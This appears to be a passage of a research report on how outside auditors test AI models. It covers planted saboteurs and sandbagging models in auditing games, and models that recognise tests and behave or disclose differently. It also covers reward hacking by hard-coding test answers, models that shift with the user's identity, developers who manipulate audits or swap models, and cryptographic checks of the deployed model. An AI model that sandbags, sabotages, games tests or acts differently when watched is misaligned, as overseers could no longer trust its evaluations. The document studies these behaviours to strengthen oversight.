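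With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Success depended heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent spotted an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Having ten guesses made it easier for the agent to succeed, but a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might well do better.

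*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a short version of Anthropic's own audit. Researchers at the company trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who normally does this job in real audits then had two hours to sort the five models into saboteurs and benign models, and he got all five right.

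The agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its own summary. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it averaged over thousands of them. The researcher recovered the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores. This is encouraging for audits that combine an agent with a person, though the test was easy because the saboteurs had no training in hiding from an audit and the auditor had an insider's tools and experience.

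The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave its auditors a much harder task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. Two of the three benign models had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, prompt the models freely and examine their internal activations, but could not train the models.

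The auditors classified one model out of five correctly. Calling every model benign would have been right for three. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90 percent for all three benign models, and were confident about deploying only Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models. They may have exaggerated their confidence, because the rules required at least 90 percent to win. One of the benign models, Yew, was a copy of the small trusted model that the auditors had for comparison. The organisers had padded Yew to look larger without changing what it did. The auditors expected more of a larger model, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious.

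### What deeper access adds

The debate over how much access auditors need predates most of these experiments. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treated black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, noted that it avoids some of the risks of deeper access, and left open when an auditor needs more. Researchers have since measured the difference deeper access makes in a few settings, and it depends a lot on what that access includes.

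In small networks, access to the weights has added little, and the ability to compute has mattered more. Before their stroke study, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, planted relationships in networks of up to 38,401 weights, which they trained on simulated patients with brain haemorrhages. Astra had a calculator that gave it either the weights or only the network's predictions. It recovered the planted relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and all 12 without them. It also found that the network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65, in all three runs with the weights and all three without. When the researchers printed the weights in the prompt and took away the calculator, Astra recovered the planted relationship in only four of six runs on networks of 3,457 weights.

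In the later stroke study, the white-box condition covered only two neural networks, neither with a planted flaw, so it measured how well Astra could describe a model, not whether it could find a flaw. Astra's description captured 95.1 percent of the variation in the networks' predictions when it had access to the weights and 94.7 percent when it did not.

In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of tiny networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Opus had a written protocol to compare the networks with, but no tools. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. The researchers also audited eight of these networks by query, with at most 150 queries per audit and no view of the weights. Each method found six of the eight flaws. The query audits took two to three minutes, whereas reading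 the weights often took tens of minutes.

Both methods did poorly on hidden triggers, which are narrow ranges of input that switch a rule off. Each method caught only one of the three networks with triggers. They caught different ones, so an auditor who used both would have found seven of the eight flaws.

These networks have at most thousands of weights, but language models have billions, so an auditor needs tools that summarise their internals. In AuditBench, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on one group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess. The three best tools overall were black-box, although they needed more control over the model's input text than a chat window gives.

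An auditor can have evidence of a flaw and still not know what to do with it. One AuditBench model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. In the UK game, a probe of Cedar's activations strongly suggested deception, but the human auditors had seen probes misfire on other models and didn't trust this one enough to act on it.

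Letting the auditors train the models helped more. In a second phase, Taylor and colleagues gave them another 80 person-hours and allowed them to briefly train each model on a correct answer to one test question. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors correctly identified it as an underperformer. They also stopped suspecting one benign model. But they lowered their estimate that Oak, the other underperformer, was holding back to 49 percent, and finished with two of the five models classified correctly. They had run out of time to try the method on the one test where Oak held back. When the organisers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training on one example also improved some benign models, so the method can make a benign model look like an underperformer.

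The largest measured gain came from access to training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), an agent had to judge whether a customer had made a model harmful by fine-tuning it (training it further) on the customer's own data. The agent audited eight harmful models and five benign ones, each 20 times with each set of tools. A basic audit cost about $1.

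With the alarm threshold set to allow false alarms in 1 percent of benign audits, the agent caught 1.4 percent of the harmful models by querying them, 23.1 percent by reading the training data, and 56.2 percent with the full set of tools. Many of the harmful models misbehaved only in response to particular inputs, and the data often showed the agent which inputs to try. An auditor without the data faces the problem of rare triggers that Srivastava analysed.

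The exact detection rates at that threshold are unreliable because each set of tools had only 100 benign audits, so 1 percent is a single false alarm. Removing only the ability to run code cut detection from 56.2 to 4.2 percent. With 5 percent false alarms allowed, the same change made almost no difference (60.1 against 59.5 percent), and detection was 6.9 percent with queries alone and 43.1 percent with the training data alone. The ranking of the tool sets therefore seems more reliable than the individual rates.

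### What sound models add to the test

Sound models serve as negative controls, which expose an auditor that is suspicious of everything.

| Audit | Flaws found | Results on sound models |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yang, stroke models, queries | 69 of 72 runs | Problem reported in 21 of 24 runs |
| Liu and Yang, simulated patients, biased network | 6 of 6 runs | False alarm in 1 of 6 runs |
| Nusrat and Nusrat, weights without tools | 16 of 18 networks | 1 false alarm and 1 without a verdict, of 5 networks |
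| Treutlein and colleagues, person with agent | 3 of 3 models | No false alarms on 2 models |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 models | False alarms on 3 of 3 models |
| Taylor and colleagues, after training access | 1 of 2 models | False alarms on 2 of 3 models |
| Egler and colleagues, all tools | 56.2% of audits | False alarms in 1% of audits, by choice of threshold |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of runs | No sound models |

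Suppose that one stroke model in ten has a serious flaw, and a hospital treats any problem Astra reports as an alarm. Astra would raise an alarm on nearly every flawed model and on about 88 percent of the sound ones. A model that set off an alarm would have about an 11 percent chance of a serious flaw, up from 10 percent before the audit. The hospital could learn much more from the audit by checking each reported problem against the model, as Liu and Yang recommend. The check requires more queries but no data on patient outcomes.

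A developer's safety claim is usually a claim that a model is sound, so the results on sound models matter at least as much as the detection rate. Opus cleared only two of the five healthy radiotherapy networks without being prompted for a final answer. It cleared a third network when the researchers forced a verdict, though it called that answer tentative. It reported a nonexistent flaw in the fourth, and its proposed repair would have turned 2,018 correct decisions into wrong ones. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat consider these results more important for clinical use than the detection rate.

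The controls also have to resemble the flawed models in everything except the flaw. In a trial round of the UK game, the benign models had no odd habits, and the auditors raised no false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues' controls had the opposite problem, because they behaved somewhat worse than Anthropic's released models. If they had behaved as well as the released models, auditors could have identified the saboteurs immediately from their scores.

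### From planted flaws to natural ones

Even with good controls, a detection rate for planted flaws may not apply to flaws that arise by accident in training. Organisers choose flaws they can describe and confirm, so planted flaws tend to be distinct and fairly large. The one flaw Astra missed in the stroke models was the smallest of the reversals.

Planting a flaw can also leave traces in a model that an accidental flaw would not. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internals, which may make the behaviour easier to find. The same concern applies to earlier successes with white-box methods. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a simple probe almost perfectly separated the coding questions that triggered a planted backdoor from those that did not. Anthropic left open whether such a probe would work on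 a model that became deceptive naturally.

Planted sandbagging could also be harder to detect than sandbagging that develops on its own. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do it without reasoning about it in writing. A model that came to sandbag on its own might plan it in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it. But such a model might resist the brief retraining that exposed Cedar.

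How often auditors find a planted flaw depends heavily on how it was planted. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 planted behaviours. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a natural flaw would resemble, so no single rate can be applied to natural flaws.

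Some of Nusrat and Nusrat's pilot networks had flaws that nobody had planted. In four networks with one planted flaw each, Opus described that flaw correctly every time but never reported a second, unplanted one. These networks approved about a quarter of the requests that should have gone to a physicist solely because a structure was missing from the patient's scan data. Another pilot network was meant to be healthy, but after training it made 2,742 errors on the test requests. Opus correctly judged that this network broke the protocol, but the fault it described accounted for only 7 percent of the errors.

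## Does the model behave the same when it is being tested?

The failure and detection rates that auditors estimate assume that a model behaves the same during an audit as it does in use. If it doesn't, even an auditor who samples perfectly and judges every answer correctly can report the wrong rate. The model may recognise a test and act differently, without anyone at the developer intending it. Or the developer may recognise the auditor's queries and treat them differently from other users' queries.

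### How well models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by collecting 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored higher than the older ones.

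Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This reasoning holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also don't show how often models suspect a test in ordinary work. In a side experiment, six models answered "test" about half the time when they read real coding conversations. A model that suspects tests everywhere may behave in use much as it does in an audit, which would help the auditor.

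Models rarely say when they suspect they are being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. But Opus 4.6 disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months, Chow (2026) reported in June in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

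### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave the same. Some of the evidence that recognition affects behaviour comes from experiments on models' written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on research into scheming, reports that covert misbehaviour went up when researchers removed the passages in which a model reasoned that it was in a test, and went down when they inserted such passages.

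Other results are weaker. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar edits to open reasoning models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and concludes that how well models detect tests can differ substantially from how much they act on that detection. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

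The newest models may behave better when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment that tempts an agent to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which went from 57 to 53 percent, but cut Fable 5.2's from 34 to 7 percent. An auditor who announced the test would have seen Fable 5.2 cheat about a fifth as often as one who didn't. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The 34 percent comes from an artificial test, so it needn't match the rate in real use.

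Anthropic's investigators examine the model's internals during audit conversations, and a judge scores whether the model treats the situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the resulting change in behaviour. Without those, a reader can't correct the reported misbehaviour rates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

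### When the model recognises the person asking

A model can also respond to who seems to be asking. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce published a study of this effect by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*. Coding tools often give the model the user's email address, so the researchers varied the address and a short note about the user while keeping the tasks the same. They used 280 identities in four equal groups:

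- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary members of the public

Claude Sonnet models then did four kinds of task under each identity, with about 100 items per task. They predicted their own behaviour in dilemmas, estimated their chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful.

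The average effects were small. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with other users that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem. It graded answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale and refused borderline requests about as often as for anyone else. The effects were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 points less confident in its own behaviour and 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. It was 14 points more suspicious of another well-known AI figure than of the average user.

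Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the study on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with ordinary users. Confidence fell in 22 of the models, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. Newer models didn't consistently shift more or less than older ones, but most of them rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. The older Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 30 percent of its reasoning traces and GLM-4.6 in 64 percent, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 percent. Among recent models, only Gemini 3.5 Flash still mentioned it often, in 63 percent of traces. An auditor who checks the reasoning for signs of recognition would now miss the effect in most leading models.

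The study probably overstates how widespread such shifts are, because the researchers scaled up only tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot. Tasks with clearer right answers, such as judging whether a transcript contained cheating, had shown no effect. The researchers also measured mostly models' descriptions of themselves rather than their performance. Still, a bias of 1.4 points would exceed the one-point margin of error that an auditor needs thousands of tests to reach, and running more tests from the same account would not reduce that bias.

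### When the developer recognises the auditor

Companies have treated inspectors' queries differently before. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to search its Ad Library for fraudulent ads, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam ads that came up. As a result, the regulators' searches made the platform look cleaner than it was.

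Most of the theory concerns simpler models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor wants to know the demographic parity gap, the share of one group that gets a yes minus the share of the other. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask whether the auditor's estimate would stay accurate if the company switched models after the audit. They assume the new model must give the same answers to the auditor's earlier queries, because the auditor could repeat one and notice a change.

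Let μ(h) be the gap for a model h, S the set of audited inputs and μ̂ the auditor's estimate. Yan and Zhang call the audit ε-manipulation-proof if |μ(h′) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h′ the company could use that gives the recorded answers on S. The guarantee therefore covers only what follows from the recorded answers.

Random sampling can give an accurate estimate without this guarantee. In a variant of Yan and Zhang's example, a lender approves every man and all 200 women who apply. The auditor queries 100 of the women and correctly finds no gap. The lender then switches to a model that rejects the other 100. The gap is now 50 points, but the new model still matches every answer the auditor recorded.

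The auditor can do much better if it knows the model is simple. Suppose the lender approves everyone above some cutoff on a 1,000-point credit score. The auditor can find the cutoff in ten queries by halving the range each time. The lender can't then move the cutoff without contradicting an earlier answer.

#### Why flexible models are harder

This advantage disappears when the model can fit any pattern of answers, because its answer on one input then implies nothing about any other. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that the range of gaps the company could still produce has a width of exactly

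2 − (q₁ + q₀),

where q₁ and q₀ are the shares of each group that the auditor has queried. The widest possible range is 2, from −1 to +1. An auditor who queries a tenth of each group reduces it only to 1.8. Which people it queries makes no difference to the width, so the cleverest strategy does no better than random sampling with the same number from each group. Random sampling still measures the model as it was during the audit, but it hardly limits what the company can deploy next.

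Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) prove in *Fairness Auditing* that the gap in favour of the group already ahead can reach at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of queries, and s is the size of the larger group. With two groups of 1,000 and half of each approved, N is 1,000. If an auditor uses all 200 of its queries on those people, the company can still create a gap of 0.8. The company could also favour the other group until the gap reaches −1, so the full range is again 1.8.

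These are worst cases, since a real company also wants its model to make good decisions. In experiments on three datasets, Godinot and colleagues found that the range did grow with a model's flexibility. The range was close to 2 for the most flexible models on two of the datasets, and very low for linear models on the larger datasets. The theorem doesn't directly cover language models, which write text and may answer the same question differently each time. But they are extremely flexible, and an auditor can query only a tiny fraction of their possible inputs. So consistency with past answers is weak protection, and an auditor would gain much more from proof that the deployed model has the same weights as the audited one.

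### Choosing the test after the answers are fixed

A dishonest company could also give false answers during the audit itself. With 400 audited people split equally between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of the gap between the groups. To catch this, an auditor can include questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from earlier queries through an ordinary account. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes a related method, checking whether the whole set of answers is plausible given what the auditor knows about the task.

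In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues add a step that hides the sample. The company first answers a large pool of questions and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then draws its sample using private information retrieval, a technique for reading database entries without revealing which ones, so the company can no longer concentrate its false answers on the sample.

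Suppose the pool has 2,000 questions, the sample has 400, and the excess gap is 10 points. In an ordinary audit, the company has to change 20 of the 400 answers. If the auditor includes five known questions, each with an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed by the company, the auditor catches the company 18 percent of the time. When the sample is hidden, the company has to change 310 of the 2,000 answers, according to the paper's formula, and the detection rate rises to 48 percent. In the paper's experiments, the detection rate often roughly doubled.

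The gain is probably smaller than that. The formula gives a number of changes sufficient to pass 95 percent of the time, which is more than the minimum needed. A standard normal approximation suggests that about 170 changes are enough, which puts detection nearer 30 percent. The method also can't show that the answers in the pool came from the deployed model. The auditor has to rely on the known questions for that, and may have few of them.

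A simpler precaution is to freeze the model before choosing the test inputs, for instance with a public random seed. The developer then can't train the model on those inputs. This doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, though, because a frozen model can still distinguish new test inputs from ordinary use.

### Realistic tests and real traffic

The obvious remedy for evaluation awareness is to make tests look more like real use. On a subset of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, three leading models answered "test" more than 83 percent of the time on average. Li and colleagues recommend publishing such scores beside the safety results, so that readers know which results come from an obvious test. An auditor can also copy Transluce's design and run the same test under several identities, including real ones, because a test with invented names and companies may miss behaviour that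 depends on a real person.

Other remedies need the developer's help. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Such adjustments require white-box access. Cam (2026) suggests in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that developers remove information about specific tests from training data, but acknowledges that the case for doing so relies heavily on intuition so far.

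An auditor could also sample real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors can't rely on test environments alone. They must "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking", he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is unconvinced by having people review random samples of interactions: "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

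Chiodo has the better argument for claims about how often a model misbehaves. In the earlier example from Srivastava's analysis, an auditor who could sample from real use needed about 30 queries to encounter a trigger, instead of 300,000. But the auditor must control how the sample is chosen. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can pick a sample that looks representative and passes a fairness test when the full data would fail. The paper recommends larger samples and access to the full dataset.

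OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with an unreleased model partly answers Steinhardt's objection, because it can expose a fault before users encounter it. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI's production evaluations of December 2025 found far less evaluation awareness than its usual pre-release tests did, and uncovered the calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Replayed conversations can still seem like tests, however. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and found that how test-like the conversations seemed still depended on which model had produced the originals. They advise using conversations from the same model family, which is easier for a developer than for an outside auditor.

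Replayed conversations also contain only requests that users have already made. If a new model is the first that could help build a novel weapon, past conversations may not include a request that would reveal this ability. To check a claim about it, an auditor has to write a new request, and the model may recognise that request as a test.

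## Is the model that was tested the one that is deployed?

Even a model that behaves the same in tests as in use may not be the model the public gets. In a black-box audit, the auditor queries whatever model the developer serves at the address it supplies. The developer could serve a more cautious version there, or train the model further after the audit, and the auditor would not see either change. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that customers can't confirm which model answered them, and outside evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one in service.

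Other parties can swap models too. Many customers reach a model through a gateway, a company that resells access to several developers' models. A gateway can save money by quietly passing requests to a cheaper model. An attacker who controls a server could tamper with its replies. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) adds that an AI company could swap in a more expensive model to inflate its results.

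Some resellers swap models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8 percent of endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. This shows how easy a swap is, though it isn't evidence that developers deceive their auditors.

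Auditors have three main ways to check whether the deployed model is the one that was tested. They can compare outputs statistically, have the model run on sealed hardware, or require a cryptographic proof. Each method gives more assurance than the one before it.

### Comparing outputs

The cheapest check uses only the model's answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers from a trusted copy of a model and from a commercial service, and tested whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. They looked for whole-model swaps and for smaller changes, such as fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights as less precise numbers to make the model cheaper to run).

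Because a model's answers vary, the test compares averages. For two answers to the same prompt, the auditor calculates the share of positions at which both have the same token. Let A be the average share for two answers from the trusted copy, B the average for two answers from the service, and C the average for one answer from each. The test statistic is A + B − 2C, which estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. If both sets of answers come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the statistic is near zero. If A and B are 0.12 and C is 0.08, the statistic is 0.08. To check whether chance could explain that value, the auditor repeatedly draws both sets from the trusted copy and counts how often the statistic is at least that large.

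With ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model. It was much weaker against the mildest quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It had a better than even chance of detecting that a small Llama model had been fine-tuned for one round on 1,000 samples, even when the samples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. If a developer keeps training a model after the audit, the model's answers may therefore reveal the change even on prompts unrelated to the new training data.

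Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven produced a different distribution of answers than the weights Meta had published.

An auditor of a closed model has no trusted copy to sample from. The auditor can save the answers received during the audit and later compare them with answers from the public service, which might reveal a change. But the change could be a routine update or a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and the auditor can't determine from the comparison whether it matters for safety.

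A passing result is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of resellers that used this test alongside another method, warns that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A substitute that differs from the audited model only on rare triggers, like the unsafe model in Srivastava's proof, would nearly always pass. Comparing benchmark scores is a poor alternative to the test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), quantized models scored almost the same as the originals, and using the substitute for only a random share of requests could bring the scores even closer.

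Zhang and colleagues call such partial swapping dilution. In their method, IRIS, the auditor asks a service for random digits or coin flips. Each language model's answers are biased in characteristic ways, so a classifier trained on earlier samples can pick out answers that the advertised model would rarely give. Suppose the advertised model gives such answers 2 percent of the time and a suspected substitute gives them 62 percent of the time. If the service gives them 20 percent of the time, then about (20 − 2)/(62 − 2), or 30 percent, of requests are going to the substitute.

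Zhang and colleagues report that when a substitute model answered 30 percent of queries, IRIS detected the swap 85 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent. These figures are for commercial models that IRIS could distinguish well enough. It estimated the share of swapped queries to within four percentage points when it had samples from the substitute, but otherwise could give only a lower limit. Rarer swaps take more queries to detect, as the rule of three implies.

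IRIS also flagged differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software, so an auditor who finds a difference still has to work out its cause.

Output comparisons probably work better against careless providers than against determined ones. A request for coin flips is easy to recognise, and a gateway could send it to the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues also cite a method called GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to pass such identity tests. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that judging a model's identity from its output alone is unreliable, even when the answers are good.

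### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Through a process called attestation, an outsider can learn what is running inside without seeing it. The hardware signs a statement of which program and data it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and the outsider checks the signature.

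*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes an audit based on such hardware. The developer and the auditor load the model, the test code and the test questions into the sealed environment, which runs the tests and signs the results. The signed results go into a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using is the one that passed. The prototype ran typical benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

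This arrangement keeps the weights secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the developer. It also avoids the guesswork of comparing outputs, because the signature covers the loaded model itself and does not depend on how often the model's answers look unusual. Zhang and colleagues report that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* treats rare swaps as a reason to fall back on trusted hardware.

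But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust that nobody with physical access to the machine has bypassed its protections. The developer or its cloud provider usually has that access. Attestation also covers only the machines that produce a signature. If a developer serves some users from machines that don't, an auditor who looks only at the machines that do won't know about the others.

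Developers have other reasons to adopt the technology. In 2025 Anthropic described early research on "Confidential Inference", which would use trusted hardware to protect its model weights from theft and to show that user data stays private. A developer that already served its models this way could support an attested audit with less work.

### Committing to the weights

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It starts with a commitment, which binds the developer to one set of weights without revealing them. To make it, the developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string. Changing a single weight would change the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights that produces the same string. The developer also mixes secret random numbers into the input, so that others can't learn about the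 weights by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

A commitment alone doesn't show that the developer uses the committed weights. To show that, the developer attaches a zero-knowledge proof to the model's answers. The proof shows that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs.

Such a proof is useful to an auditor only if checking it takes much less work than running the model. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a classic method can check a product with far less arithmetic than computing it takes. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random column of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C × r. For matrices with 4,000 rows and columns, computing the product by the ordinary method takes 64 billion multiplications,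 while the check takes 48 million. If any entry of C is wrong, the two results will almost always differ, provided the numbers in r are drawn from a large enough range.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier can't see the matrices. The prover encodes a record of the whole computation with so much redundancy that any false step would corrupt a large share of the encoded entries. The prover commits to this record, and the verifier then checks a few entries at random. If a false record would fail at half the positions, the chance that it passes 128 independent checks is 2⁻¹²⁸. Random masking prevents the checked entries from revealing anything about the weights.

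The prover can compute the positions without the verifier present by hashing its own commitment, so it can't know them until it has fixed the record. The hash has the same role as Ana's hidden coin in the example with the two pens. Anyone can then check the finished proof without contacting the prover, so a regulator or a second auditor can use the same file.

### How FlashProve works

Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype of such a system, in November 2026. Its researchers built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that it relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to resist attacks by quantum computers. The process has four steps:

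1. The provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. On the test model this took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.
2. A user sends a prompt. The provider runs the model, returns the answer at once and keeps a record of both.
3. Separate hardware repeats the computation from that record. It logs each matrix multiplication, rounding and other operation, and generates a proof that these used the committed weights and led to the recorded answer.
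4. The user checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. This takes an ordinary processor and no copy of the weights.

The proof hides the model's weights and intermediate values but not its architecture, according to 孙 (2026) in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese-language account of Anthropic's technical report.

The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. An earlier open-source system, VerInf, had produced a proof for the same model.

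| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Proving hardware | One DGX Spark | One H100 and 24 CPU cores |
| Work proved | 1,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens per request |
| Time to prove | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds for one request, 223 seconds for 24 |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | About 19 MB |
| Time to verify | 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads |

The results aren't directly comparable, because a DGX Spark is a desktop machine, an H100 is a data-centre chip, and the two systems proved somewhat different things. But an auditor can check a 19 MB file in seconds on an office computer, which wasn't possible with a 93.6 GB file. The check takes about 21 seconds on a single thread.

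FlashProve has less computation to prove because Maverick is a mixture of experts. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the model runs one shared block and one of 128 specialised blocks for each token, so only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights are active for any token. The prover works only on the active weights, but must also prove that the model picked the right specialised blocks. Proving a model of the same size that used all its weights for every token would presumably take much more computation.

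#### What it costs

The press reports put FlashProve's speed at about 110 tokens per second, which is 24 requests times 1,024 tokens, divided by 223 seconds. This counts every token in the request, most of which may belong to the prompt. In the main test, each proof covered only the first output token. In another test, the proofs covered every token of the reply. 孙 reports that this took no measurably longer, but that the speed was about 39 tokens per second when counting only reply tokens.

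Proving which model answered took FlashProve about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) gives the range as 70 to 95 times. 孙 specifies that the baseline was prefill, when a model reads its prompt all at once. Writing a reply one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token, so the ratio for a long reply may be lower.

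A developer would only need to prove a sample of its answers. An auditor could pick 300 at random from a complete record of answers already given and require the developer to prove each one. By the rule of three, the auditor would have about a 95 percent chance of catching a developer that used a different model for 1 percent of its answers. If every request fits FlashProve's size limit, one H100 could produce the 300 proofs in about 46 minutes, and the auditor could check them in about an hour and a half. For an audit, the time needed to produce proofs seems less of an obstacle than the limits on what FlashProve can prove.

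#### What it can't yet prove

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, very roughly 750 words of English for the prompt and reply together. That is enough for a short question but not for the long agent tasks on which many safety claims depend. Other systems may handle longer requests. The startup Attestable, which announced its system in August, reports a limit of 16,000 tokens and labels its results as alpha, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

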